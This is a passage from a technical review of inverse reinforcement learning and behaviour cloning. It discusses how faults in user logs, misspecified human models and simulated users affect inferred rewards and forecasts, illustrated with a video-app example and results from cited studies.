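The choice of *h* does not affect the forecast when a change adds a known amount to the reward of an action and leaves the transition probabilities alone. Adding the amount and then shaping the reward gives the same result as shaping it and then adding the amount. Suppose the app places an advert before each clip, and sitting through it lowers the viewer's reward for watching by 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the forecast is that watching falls from 80% to 33%, whatever the reward for leaving, although that anchor mattered a lot for the one-clip app.

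The forecast still depends on the discount factor, and with a factor of 0 it is 60%. It also requires knowing how much the fifteen-second advert lowers the viewer's payoff, in the model's units. The company doesn't know this, but a log in which adverts or prices have already varied could help it convert seconds into those units. Before fitting a model, a team can therefore separate planned changes that only alter payoffs by known amounts from those that alter what happens next, and be much more careful with the second group.

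In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose averaging the rewards that fit the observed behaviour and using the average to plan behaviour in a new environment. They argue that choosing one of these rewards arbitrarily is too optimistic, and that preparing for the worst of them can be too cautious.

An average over rewards depends on how one weights them. Lazzati and Metelli prove that treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely makes some policies more likely than others before any data are considered. They define a different region of rewards that gives every relevant policy the same weight, and find a simple formula for the average over it. If a person always chooses optimally, the average reward in each state they visited is 1 for the recorded action and 0 for the others. Under maximum causal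 entropy, if the person visits every state, the average reward is the logarithm of the policy, apart from a change of scale.

With this reward every state is worth 0, so a viewer who follows the softmax rule will behave the same way after any change to the transition probabilities. The forecast for the one-clip app is 80%. Lazzati and Metelli computed the best policy for the average reward instead of a softmax policy, but their simulations gave a similar result. They used a ten-by-ten grid and reversed the direction of the arrow actions in the new environment. The resulting policies repeated the demonstrated actions as much as possible.

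Repeating what an expert did is a sensible plan for a robot when nothing else is known. But predicting that people will repeat their past behaviour after a redesign assumes that they won't respond to it, and behaviour cloning makes the same assumption with less work.

### Assumptions from psychology

Psychology can supply information missing from the log by restricting the possible planners. Computational rationality explains behaviour in terms of people's limits, and researchers have measured many of these, such as how long the eyes rest on a word or how well people remember a layout. If a person's goal is also known, their behaviour can reveal their particular limits.

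*Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, a 2016 study of menu search, used only the times at which people clicked to infer their cognitive limits, such as how long each glance lasted and how likely they were to recall where an item was. No formula gives the probability of a click time for a given set of limits, because the simulated user must first learn how to search with those limits. Approximate Bayesian computation uses simulation instead. It proposes values for the limits, trains a simulated user with them, compares that user's click times with the recorded ones, and favours the values that give a close match. This produces a range of plausible values for each limit. The study also fitted the model to individual users.

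The inference is believable because the researchers supplied a preference that was not in doubt. People looking for an item in a menu want to find it quickly, and researchers can check the inferred length of a glance with an eye tracker. Rawat and Rust describe a similar case in tennis, where Anderson and colleagues (2025) inferred what professional players believe about their chances with different serves. They could do so because they supplied the preference there too, and it is reasonable to assume that a player wants to win the game.

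*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) turns this into a general framework. A planner takes a list of parameters, which can include a reward, a discount factor, beliefs about the world and limits on reasoning, and produces behaviour. The researcher fixes some parameters as a standard for what the decision-maker ought to do, and infers the rest from the recorded behaviour. In the paper's main example, the model penalises the decision-maker for departing from default ways of acting, picturing the world and revising beliefs. The size of each penalty then describes how the person falls short of the standard. A hospital could fix a treatment guideline as the standard and use such a model to describe how doctors' decisions differ from it.

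Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that the description depends on "our conscious choices for forward and inverse planners". With a different standard, the same record would yield different biases, as Armstrong and Mindermann would predict. The framework's advantage is that it lists its assumptions, so others can dispute them.

Armstrong and Mindermann considered whether computational rationality could remove the need for such choices. On this view, apparent errors may be the best use of limited brains in the environments where they evolved. If so, we would know what planner to expect. They judged this approach extremely difficult in practice. It also relies on the assumption, which they consider certainly false, that people want roughly what evolution favoured.

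Psychology can narrow the possible explanations for why someone watches clips after midnight, but it can't reduce them to one. Experiments can measure how fast the viewer tires, how steeply they discount future rewards in other settings and how well they predict their own bedtime. Each measurement rules out some of the planners that would otherwise fit the behaviour. But nobody gave the viewer a task, as an experimenter does in a menu study, so researchers still have to assume the viewer's goal or ask about it.

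## How faults in the record and changes of setting mislead the model

Even a perfect log would leave some of a person's preferences undetermined. Real logs also have several faults that matter even to a team that only needs forecasts. They cover some situations much better than others, contain only the options the product offered, omit things people knew when they acted, and combine records from people who want different things.

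### Small errors that add up

Suppose a team clones viewers' behaviour from the video app's log and uses the clone as a simulated viewer. Most real viewers leave before midnight, but the clone occasionally continues past the point where a real viewer would have left, and reaches one in the morning after sixty clips. The log contains few examples of that state, so the clone is likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from anything recorded. This process, called compounding error, comes from the same lack of records as extrapolation error in value learning, but it can occur in a model that doesn't estimate action values.

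Errors compound in a cloned model only when its own output shapes its later inputs. An app that uses the model just to guess the next tap gives it the viewer's true situation each time, so one wrong guess does not affect the next.

Supervised learning theory usually assumes that a model's predictions do not influence the cases it will meet later. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that imitation breaks this assumption, and they proved a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the task's length. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Offline Behavioral Data Selection*, give it as

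shortfall in total reward ≤ ε*T*²

Here *T* is the number of steps and ε is the average error per step in the states that the person being copied reaches. With an error of 0.01 over 100 steps, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100. If errors did not compound, the expected loss would be on the order of 0.01 × 100 = 1. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the total reward is at most 100, so the bound does not rule out total failure.

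In a simple bad case, the clone has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and, after its first mistake, gets every later step wrong too. It then loses about 37 of the 100 steps on average. Early mistakes do the most damage. A finer version of the bound weights the error at each step by the number of steps remaining, so an error at the start can do 100 times as much damage as one at the end.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the expected loss from cloning need not grow quadratically with session length. The analysis uses the usual log-probability objective and assumes that a person always does the same thing in the same state, and that the person's true policy is among the candidates the algorithm considers. A candidate that departs from the person's behaviour somewhere in 10% of sessions then has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of fitting 100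 recorded sessions without a contradiction. The number of recorded sessions therefore limits the chance of going wrong anywhere in a session, however long sessions are, and the expected loss grows only in proportion to their length. The result also requires the algorithm to fit one policy for all steps, because the quadratic growth returns if it fits a separate policy for each step.

Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, varying the length of the task while keeping the total available reward fixed. As the task got longer, the clone's shortfall stayed the same or shrank slightly.

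Models of people rarely meet the first condition, because the softmax choice rule assumes that people do not always do the same thing in the same state. Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when demonstrators act partly at random. Growth becomes linear again if no single wrong action does much harm, which is plausible for a mistaken tap in a video app but less so for a cancelled subscription or a wrong dose.

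A low prediction error on logged data can also be a poor guide to how a clone will perform. Lei and colleagues trained clones of skilled policies for simulated robots and found that a random 5% or less of the data was enough to reach 90% of the performance achieved with all of it. Lower test error meant better performance when the logged states came from the skilled policy itself, but the two were much less closely related when the states came from weaker policies and the actions were relabelled to match the skilled one. Much of the test error in that case came from states that a skilled policy seldom visits.

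### Remedies for drift

Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train the clone over several rounds of interaction. In methods of this kind, the clone acts, and the demonstrator then shows what they would have done in the states the clone reached. This can work with a paid driving instructor, but an app cannot ask its viewers what they would do after a sixtieth clip they never watched.

Other people's records can sometimes make up for the missing answers. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (Chang, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) combines a few records of the target person with a large log from other people, who may behave quite differently. Its method, MILO, builds a pessimistic world model from the large log, as Offline ML-IRL does. It then searches for a policy whose states and actions inside the world model are hard to tell apart from the target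 person's, rather than recovering a reward.

The copy can now learn from what happens after a mistake, because the world model predicts the consequences. Chang and colleagues' bound on the shortfall has two parts. One grows with the square of the task's length but approaches zero as the large log grows, and the other grows only in proportion to the length. In a test with a simulated humanoid robot, they used 100 state-action pairs from an expert and a million transitions from a policy whose score was 46% of the expert's. MILO imitated the expert successfully, while cloning failed both with the 100 pairs alone and with the two datasets pooled.

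The large log must still cover the states and actions of the person being copied. To simulate one viewer's late-night sessions, a team could use other viewers' sessions to learn what the app serves at that hour. If the viewer has a habit that nobody else shares, the world model can't reliably predict what follows from it.

Sometimes the recorded actions are right but the log contains the states in the wrong proportions. An app might record every session on phones but only one in ten on televisions. A clone with limited capacity will fit mainly phone behaviour, even if people watch mostly on television. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called DrilDICE for this problem. It searches for the weighting of the recorded states under which the clone's current error is largest, retrains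 the clone with those weights, and repeats.

Without limits, the weighting would put all the weight on the single worst state. DrilDICE therefore allows only proportions of states that some policy could produce in that environment, and it penalises weightings far from the proportions in the log. Seo and colleagues tested it in several settings, including a grid of four rooms where some rooms appeared in the data too often, as they might if the cameras ran at different speeds. It performed better under such distortions than existing offline imitation methods. But the method assumes that the recorded actions are correct and that the environment has not changed, and it cannot give weight to a state with no records.

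When the environment changes, a model can at least stop before it goes badly wrong. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) starts with all the candidate policies that fit the old log perfectly. Its algorithm, SeqRejectron, runs one of them, keeps a small set of the others as checks, and ends the run as soon as one of the checks would act differently. For example, two candidate models of a viewer might both fit a phone log, but on a new television layout one would keep watching and the other would leave. The phone log can't show which is right.

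To choose the checks, the algorithm needs recordings of the same person or expert in the new setting. These need only contain states, such as which screens appeared, and not the buttons pressed. Goel and colleagues prove that the resulting policy rarely stops in the old setting and loses little before stopping in the new one. With 1,000 candidate policies and 95% confidence, their formula requires about a million sessions from each setting to keep both the stopping rate in the old setting and the relative loss in the new one below roughly 10%. The guarantee does not limit how often the policy stops in the new setting, and no recordings exist for a design that nobody has used yet.

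### Options people never saw

An app's recommender selects the clips each viewer can choose from. If it never offers documentaries, nobody in the log watches one, and a model that doesn't account for what was offered will treat this as evidence that viewers dislike them.

Suppose the home screen always shows a comedy and a cookery clip, and also shows a documentary on 5% of visits. A viewer likes all three equally and picks at random among those shown. The log will contain about 29 comedies for every documentary. A researcher who assumes that all three were always available, and that the viewer does not look ahead, will conclude from the softmax rule that the reward for a comedy is 3.4 higher than for a documentary, when the two are actually equal. If the documentary never appeared, this researcher would give it a reward of minus infinity, although the log contains no information about how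 much the viewer likes documentaries.

Tran and colleagues describe the same problem in travel. If a route was unavailable, or only certain travellers had access to it, a flexible reward function can encode this as a preference. Researchers who model whole routes also have to guess which alternatives a driver considered, because a road network has far too many routes to list. The review cites Frejinger and colleagues (2009), who showed that such guesses can bias the estimates, even with unlimited data, unless the model corrects for how the researcher selected the alternatives.

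The basic remedy is to record which options the app displayed at each choice and include only those in the softmax formula. In the example, this brings the estimated difference back to 0. It doesn't help if the viewer never noticed the documentary at the bottom of the screen, because the log then lists an option the viewer didn't really have.

Recommenders also choose which viewers see each item. Suppose 20% of viewers are documentary fans who watch 80% of the documentaries they are offered, and everyone else watches 10%. If the app offers documentaries only to the fans, the watch rate in the log is 80%. Offering them to everyone would lower it to 24%. Importance sampling can correct for this, but only if every viewer had some chance of being offered a documentary, and many recommenders give some viewers no chance. Making a small share of recommendations at random would fix this in future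 logs, but it would also show some people clips they do not want.

### Causes the log omits

People often act on things that the product does not record. Economists' models of choice allow for this with random shocks, but the standard version draws a new shock at every choice. It therefore does not capture influences that persist, such as a child who is in the room all evening and affects every choice in the session.

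*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies hidden causes of this lasting kind. In its set-up, each session has a context that the person can see but that is missing from the log. The new system can see the context when it runs, and it has to learn from the log what the person would do in each context. The mix of contexts may have changed since the log was made.

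Suppose a viewer watches drama when alone and cartoons with a child. The log records drama on 70% of evenings and cartoons on 30%, but not who was in the room. A new television can detect who is there, so the company wants to know what the viewer watches in each case. The log fits this viewer, who was alone on 70% of evenings, but it fits equally well a viewer who was alone on 30% of evenings, watched cartoons then, and put on drama for the child.

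If the company knows that the viewer was alone on 70% of evenings, it can rule out the second explanation. If it doesn't know, more evenings of the same data will not help, and a system that picks the wrong explanation will get every evening wrong. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the context has no effect on what the environment does next, there are at least as many contexts as actions, and nobody knows how the mix of contexts has shifted. Imitation from the log alone is then impossible, because two policies can produce identical logs even though each is the best possible under its own reward function and one of them is the worst possible under the other's.

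The problem is much easier when the context affects what happens next but not the reward. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that any policy which reproduces the logged frequencies of states and actions is then optimal, provided the log includes every context the new system will encounter. A slow internet connection might be such a context, if it changes which clips load but not which clips the viewer enjoys. Most hidden causes in a product log probably affect both the reward and what happens next, since tiredness and company change what people want as well as what happens to them.

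Even when the mix of contexts stays the same, the log may not show which explanation is right. If the viewer was alone on exactly half of the evenings, both explanations predict equal amounts of drama and cartoons. When several policies fit, the system can pick one at random at the start of each session, which guarantees a better result than always using the worst one. Tennenholtz and colleagues offer a stronger remedy, which is to reweight the logged sessions while the system learns from real rewards. They prove that this reaches the best policy despite an unknown shift, and they tested it in simulations of a recommender and of a robot that helps a person dress. But it requires a known reward and live interaction, and a team working from a log has neither. Such a team would probably gain more from recording the context, or at least surveying how common each context was, than from a better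 algorithm.

### Several kinds of people in one log

Differences between people are another hidden cause, which researchers can partly recover because the same person makes many choices. Suppose half of an app's viewers watch 90% of the comedies they are offered and 10% of the cookery clips, while the other half do the reverse. Overall, viewers watch half of the comedies and half of the cookery clips they are offered. A single reward fitted to everyone would therefore describe a viewer who is indifferent between the two, although the app has no such viewers. After someone has watched one comedy, the chance that they will watch the next is 82%, but this pooled model would still predict 50%.

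Islam's doctoral dissertation, *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), examines this in a tutoring program that teaches probability to undergraduates. Before most problems, students chose whether to solve the problem alone, work on it with the tutor, or read a worked example. The models had to predict these choices from 142 measurements, such as how long a student took per step and how many hints they had requested.

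The starting point is energy-based distribution matching (EDM), an offline method that Jarrett and colleagues published in 2020. It clones the recorded actions, but it also trains the same network to make the recorded states probable, so the model learns something about where the person's behaviour leads. EM-EDM extends this to several groups of people by alternating between two steps:

1. For each student, compute how probable the recorded choices are under each group's current policy, and from this the probability that the student belongs to each group.
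2. Refit each group's policy with EDM, using the students who probably belong to it, and update the sizes of the groups.

Islam kept only the 53 of 128 students who had done well, judged by how their class rank changed between a test before the training and one after it. Trained on the 24 students from 2021 and tested on the 29 from 2022, EM-EDM predicted 74.5% of choices correctly, EDM 66.9%, and plain cloning 32.8%, which is no better than guessing among three options. Since EDM's objective includes cloning, the wide gap between EDM and plain cloning suggests that the cloning baseline was badly fitted. The comparison between EM-EDM and EDM is more informative.

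Islam interprets the groups as students with different reward functions, but EM-EDM never computes a reward. It groups students by policy, and differences in policy could reflect different knowledge or habits as easily as different goals. When Islam fitted the model to all 53 students, the four groups had 25, 13, 11 and 4 members and did not differ significantly in test scores or training time. The method also needs some of a student's choices before it can place them in a group, so for a new student's first problem it can rely only on the groups' sizes.

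Grouping did not always help with hospital records of patients at risk of septic shock. Islam reports the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking of the options. The AUC rose from 0.635 with EDM to 0.779 with EM-EDM on the largest of three datasets, and from 0.553 to 0.605 on one of the two smaller ones. On the other smaller dataset, from the Mayo Clinic, it fell from 0.640 to 0.597.

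A person's approach can also change partway through a session. A student might start by trying to understand everything and end by trying to finish. THEMES, the next method in the dissertation, therefore cuts each trajectory into stretches in which the measurements follow a steady pattern. It applies EM-EDM to these stretches instead of to whole trajectories. It then infers a reward for using each strategy in each kind of stretch, uses that reward to adjust the cuts, and repeats.

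When trained on earlier semesters and tested on later ones, with 89 successful students in all, THEMES had an average AUC of 0.879, compared with 0.847 for EM-EDM and 0.801 for EDM. A version with the cuts but only one policy had an AUC of 0.783, lower than EDM without any cuts. A version with cuts and several policies but no inferred reward reached 0.875. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from combining cuts with several policies, and the inferred reward added only 0.004. This is good evidence that students' behaviour changes during a session, but weak evidence about what they were pursuing.

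### Good and poor examples

Training only on successful students throws away more than half of the data. The discarded students may have made many sensible choices, and they reached states that the successful ones never did. HALIDE, the third method, puts them back but gives their choices less weight. It measures each student's learning gain as

(score after − score before) / √(1 − score before)

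where 1 is full marks. It standardises these gains and converts them into weights between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve. At one natural setting of the curve's steepness, an average student gets a weight of 0.5, a student one standard deviation above average gets 0.73, and one a standard deviation below gets 0.27. The weights affect only how the policies are fitted. The method still assigns stretches to groups by behaviour alone.

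Islam tested it on 244 students from five semesters, 94 of whom counted as successful. The figures are average AUCs for predicting choices in a later semester.

| Training data | One policy (EDM) | Cuts and groups (THEMES, HALIDE) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful students, equal weights | 0.766 | 0.803 |
| Successful students, weighted by gain | 0.769 | 0.813 |
| All students, equal weights | 0.774 | 0.769 |
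| All students, weighted by gain | 0.773 | 0.827 |

Adding the less successful students without ranking them lowered the AUC of the method with cuts and groups from 0.803 to 0.769, while adding them with ranking raised it to 0.827. The simpler EDM gained slightly from the extra students, whether or not they were ranked. The results are noisy. Scores varied by around 0.1 between the four test periods, and a statistical test found no significant difference between several of the methods.

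Adding lower-quality hospital records also had mixed effects. On the largest dataset, adding them without ranking raised the AUC of THEMES from 0.845 to 0.858, and ranking them raised it further to 0.874. On one of the smaller datasets, adding them unranked lowered the AUC from 0.725 to 0.679. Ranking them brought it back up only to 0.700, and the best result on that dataset, 0.742, came from weighting the good records and leaving out the rest. Poor examples seem worth including when good ones leave large gaps, but otherwise may do more harm than good.

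HALIDE also needs an outcome to rank people by. The tutor had test scores from before and after the training, but a video app has nothing comparable, and ranking viewers by minutes watched would assume that watching more is better. All of a student's choices get the same weight, so a good decision by a weak student counts for less than a bad one by a strong student. Islam acknowledges this and warns that the ranking may partly reflect how well prepared students were at the start.

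Weighting by success also makes the model describe successful students more than others. That may be reasonable for a tutor that recommends what successful students do, but not for a team that wants to know how ordinary students will respond to a new design, because it also needs to predict the responses of those who struggle.

### People who are still learning

Most of the methods so far assume that a person follows one policy throughout the log. But someone new to a product is still finding out what it offers and what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. A model that treats every early choice as a considered one will overrate the genres the person tried and dropped.

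What can be inferred from the log depends on how the person learns. One option is to assume only that the person's choices improve until, on average, they lose almost nothing compared with always making the best choice. This is called no-regret learning. Finding such a person's favourite is easy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a system that always guesses the person's most recent choice will do almost as well as the person. But no method can reliably recover the rewards themselves. If someone ends up watching only thrillers, the log is enough to infer that they prefer thrillers, but not whether dramas are a close second or a distant one. That difference matters when a recommender has run out of thrillers and has to suggest something else.

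The other possibility is that the person follows the softmax rule throughout, using estimates of the rewards that gradually become accurate. Such a person still chooses dramas occasionally, and how often they do so shows how much they like dramas. For this case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that it works to count how often the person has made each choice since the beginning and find the rewards that would produce those frequencies. The early, uninformed choices distort the counts, but their share shrinks as the log grows.

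The error from choices made while the person was still learning can shrink slowly. Suppose thrillers are worth 2 more than dramas to someone who at first chooses between them at random. After 100 random choices and 100 based on accurate estimates, the method infers a difference of about 0.8. After 900 choices of the second kind, it still infers only 1.7. Few people watch a thousand films on one service, so a team would do better to discard the early part of the log, if it can tell when the learning ended.

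The proofs also assume that the person's true rewards stay fixed while the person's estimates of them improve. In the tutoring data, a student who moves from worked examples to solving problems alone may have acquired a new goal, as THEMES assumes, or may have kept the same goal and become better at probability. Both explanations predict the same choices. If recommendations change what a viewer enjoys, there is no fixed reward for the viewer's estimates to approach.

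## Tests in simulation, where the right answer is known

A log does not record what the viewer wanted, so researchers can't directly measure how wrong an inferred reward is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out that asking people does not fully solve this, because researchers must then make assumptions about how people report their preferences. Experimenters also can't choose which biases a volunteer has. In a simulation, they write the reward, program a simulated person to pursue it with biases they choose, and give the inference method only the resulting behaviour. They can then compare the inferred reward with the true one.

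Simulation tests are limited because they also rely on assumptions about how people behave. A method that handles one programmed bias may still fail with real people, who have several biases at once, including some that nobody has described. The benchmark tests of offline IRL mostly used demonstrators who behaved roughly as the methods assume. The experiments below deliberately violate those assumptions.

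### How reward errors grow with errors in the model of people

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct model of how people choose gives a nearly correct reward. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

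In the worst case, an almost correct model of how people choose can still lead to a badly wrong estimate of what they like. One of their examples can be adapted to viewers who set a volume slider anywhere between 0 and 1. A number θ describes each viewer's taste, from quiet (0) to loud (1). Viewers follow the softmax choice rule that the researcher assumes, except that those with very quiet tastes are strongly drawn to one tiny stretch at the loud end. The stretch is so narrow that they hardly ever land on it, so their overall behaviour is almost exactly what the researcher assumes. But if the log holds only a single record, from that stretch, the researcher infers a θ near 1 when the truth is near 0.

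Hong and colleagues prove that one can construct such a case for any log of any task with continuous actions. They consider it unlikely in practice because the quirks have to occur exactly at the recorded actions, while nearly identical actions remain improbable.

They also give a condition that rules such cases out. For each action, the logarithm of its probability, plotted against the reward parameters, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount *c*. An action that becomes less likely as θ rises then cannot become more likely again later. Under this condition,

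expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × average KL divergence in the states the person visits

For a very large log, the assumed model at the true reward fits worse than a perfect model would, by an amount equal to the divergence. The inferred reward gives the assumed model its best fit, which can't be better than a perfect model's. The fit at the true reward is therefore below this best fit by at most the divergence. Because the curve of fit against reward has a curvature of at least *c*, this limits how far the true reward can be from the inferred one. The bound applies to the squared error, so halving the maximum error it allows requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

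The condition can fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing someone go up therefore supports two separate ranges of θ.

Their bound on the effect of a wrong discount factor is also too loose to be useful in practice. In the watch-or-leave example, with rewards between −1 and 1, the bound allows a divergence of up to 3.6 when the assumed discount factor is 0.89 and the true one is 0.9. The actual divergence is about 0.0002.

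The experiments were more encouraging. In three small grids, a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal worth 3, and the method had to infer the value of the goal. Some simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, and others discounted the future too heavily. The method's model of the person included neither bias. The error in the inferred value grew less than proportionately with the divergence, and small divergences gave small errors. Hong and colleagues found the same in a lunar-landing game, where the method had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or had not finished learning to fly.

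Hong and colleagues then collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers cloned a policy from the pooled landings and treated it as the true human behaviour. As they mixed more of the clone into a model of a near-perfect pilot, the error in the inferred landing position fell steadily.

This last test is easier than the problem researchers face. Mixing in the right answer guarantees that every step improves the model, whereas a researcher who adds a bias to a model may make it worse. The "true" human was also a clone of ten people's average behaviour, and the method had only one number to infer.

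### Why these results and the pessimistic theorems are both right

Skalse and Abate prove that almost any error in the assumed choice rule or discount factor can ruin an inferred reward. They disagree with Hong and colleagues partly because the two groups measure errors in the reward differently. In an app with one clip, a viewer who watches 50.1% of the time has a reward for watching of 0.004, and a viewer who watches 49.9% of the time has a reward of −0.004. Confusing the two is a tiny error by Hong and colleagues' measure but the largest possible by Skalse and Abate's, which compares rankings. A team can ignore this error if it only wants a forecast, but not if it wants to know whether watching is good for the viewer.

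Hong and colleagues also assume that the reward can be identified from the log, which removes the shaping terms that Skalse and Abate use to build their worst cases. Skalse and Abate's discounting example needs very large changes in the reward, whereas the grid experiments allowed only values between 1 and 4. Most of the protection against these worst cases comes from such limits, which the researcher has to justify in a real application.

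Even a small error in the inferred reward can matter after a redesign. Hong and colleagues give no bound on how well a system using the inferred reward would perform in a new environment, because some environments amplify small differences between the true and inferred rewards.

### Wrong beliefs about the options

A user model can mistake an option the viewer never noticed, such as a documentary at the bottom of the screen, for one they rejected. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) measures how much damage such mistakes do. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they overlooked the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

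In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, a person crossed a grid containing lava, picking the best route from a limited set. The robot knew which route the person picked but was wrong about which routes were in the set. It inferred how much the person minded lava and time, then planned its own route. They define regret as the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the real set, so negative regret means the mistake helped. Each row averages 24 cases.

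| Was the best route open to the person? | The robot's mistake about the options | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left some out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Added some | −0.04 |
| Yes | Left some out and added others | −0.001 |
| No | Added some | 0.228 |
| No | Left some out and added others | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so most mistakes did not change the robot's route. The figure of 2.059 comes from a few cases of high regret, the worst being 24.7. In these cases, the person picks the better of two poor routes, but the robot's list omits the worse one and includes several better routes that the person didn't have. The chosen route is then the worst on the robot's list, so the robot infers that the person likes lava.

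Freedman and colleagues prove why the first two rows mirror each other exactly. If the person would pick the same route from either set, swapping the real and assumed sets turns a loss into an equal gain, so the average regret is zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

They suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since the disasters happen only when the robot has left some out. But assuming too many is what made the viewer seem to dislike documentaries, so this is only a fallback for teams that can't record what was on the screen. The option sets were also random, unlike people's blind spots. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as someone might if they took "goal" to mean "end". The robot did not know this, and the regret was 0.666.

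### Wrong beliefs about consistency

The softmax rule often includes a rationality coefficient, β, which multiplies the action values before the exponential. When β is 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they almost always take the best action. Many researchers set it to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested what happens when that value is wrong.

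They found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose we know that a viewer prefers either comedy or cookery by 1 unit of reward, but not which, and the viewer taps cookery once. The odds that the viewer prefers cookery are then e^β to 1. With β = 1 they are 2.7 to 1, and if the tap was a mistake, a few taps on comedy would correct the estimate. With β = 5 they are 148 to 1, so if the viewer is careless, a researcher who assumes this value will treat a mistaken tap as near-proof that the viewer prefers cookery.

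Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by giving each simulated person four known rewards to pursue and observing five responses for each reward. They then inferred an unknown reward from five more responses. When the simulated people followed the softmax rule but chose erratically, estimating β worked much better than assuming β = 1, and about as well as knowing the true value. It also helped with people who were short-sighted or cared only about the most intense moment of an experience, though knowing the actual bias often helped far more. It made no difference for people who were too optimistic about their chances. Their behaviour didn't resemble softmax choice at any β, and the best-fitting value changed from one reward to another.

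The researchers then tried the method with seven people, who pursued assigned rewards in a grid, so the right answer was again known. For each of five rewards, each person gave five demonstrations, using deliberately slippery controls, and five comparisons between routes. Fitting β on four of the rewards improved inference of the fifth from demonstrations, but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the program could choose which kind of question to ask, because it could avoid asking for demonstrations that people were bad at giving.

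The study had only seven participants, but the larger obstacle for a product team is calibrating β. The viewers in a log weren't assigned a known reward, so the team can't separate their carelessness from the strength of their preferences. If 80% of choices are to watch, for example, the team can infer only that β times the difference in value is 1.386. A team that has to guess β would do better to guess low.

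### When flawed behaviour reveals more

Chan and colleagues found that a perfectly rational person is often not the easiest to learn from. The two viewers in this report's first example illustrate why. The far-sighted viewer sits through a dull clip whether its reward is −1 or 0, because better clips will follow. The short-sighted viewer leaves if the reward is −1 and stays if it is 0, so a researcher who knows how short-sighted this viewer is can tell how much they dislike the clip.

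Chan and colleagues simulated people by altering one part at a time of the equation that defines action values. These included people who overrate their control over events, expect good luck, or feel losses more than gains. In 20 small random environments with 64 possible rewards, every type except people who feel losses more than gains had at least one setting that made inference more accurate than perfect rationality did. Many other settings made it less accurate, and the comparison used the best setting of each type.

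They repeated the test with a simulated driver merging into traffic, who had one of four possible rewards. They scored the inference by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. Guessing evenly among the four gives 1.386. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the log loss was 1.383, barely better than guessing. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, it was 0.690, about the same as narrowing the four rewards down to two. The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the reward, while the one who planned three swerved off the road to overtake when the reward for speed was high enough.

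All this depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues interpreted the flawed behaviour with the ordinary softmax model, the result could be worse than ignoring the behaviour altogether. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because they can't see the large reward further off, and fitting the softmax model to this behaviour gives the two rewards about the same value.

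An approximate model was often enough to avoid this. Knowing that someone is short-sighted, but not by how much, usually gave better results than assuming softmax choice, and so did using a somewhat different formula for short-sightedness. This fits Hong and colleagues' result that better models of people lead to better inferred rewards. But Chan and colleagues specified which kind of flaw to look for, and logs of real behaviour don't include that information.

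### Realistic people and useful people

Many teams want a simulated user for training a system, and they usually choose the one whose behaviour most closely resembles recorded behaviour. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, Monash University, 2026) tested whether that is a good way to choose on two tasks, driving on a motorway and taking an object from someone's hand.

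For driving, they built eight models of human drivers. Three followed standard traffic formulas (Gipps, Krauß and IDM), three were neural networks trained to copy drivers recorded by drones above German motorways, and two accelerated and steered at random. For the handover task, they built six models of the person giving the object, two from simple geometric rules and four learned from 1,281 recorded hand movements.

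The experiment had four steps.

1. Fit every model to one part of the recordings, and fit a second copy to the rest for testing.
2. Score the first copies for realism. Some scores compared whole trajectories, after compressing them to a few numbers, and measured similarity to real ones or variety. Others compared single features such as speed or the distance to the car in front.
3. Train a robot policy by reinforcement learning with each model as its only human partner, three times over.
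4. Test every policy with every second copy, and average the rewards.

Jiang and colleagues then asked how good a policy would result from picking the most realistic model. They report regret on a scale from 0, for picking the best training partner, to 1, for picking the worst.

| Realism score | Regret, driving | Regret, handover |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance (overall similarity of trajectories) | 0.85 | 1.00 |
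| Density (how closely simulated trajectories cluster around real ones) | Mostly 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Coverage (share of real trajectories with a simulated one nearby) | 0.00 to 0.20 | 1.00 |
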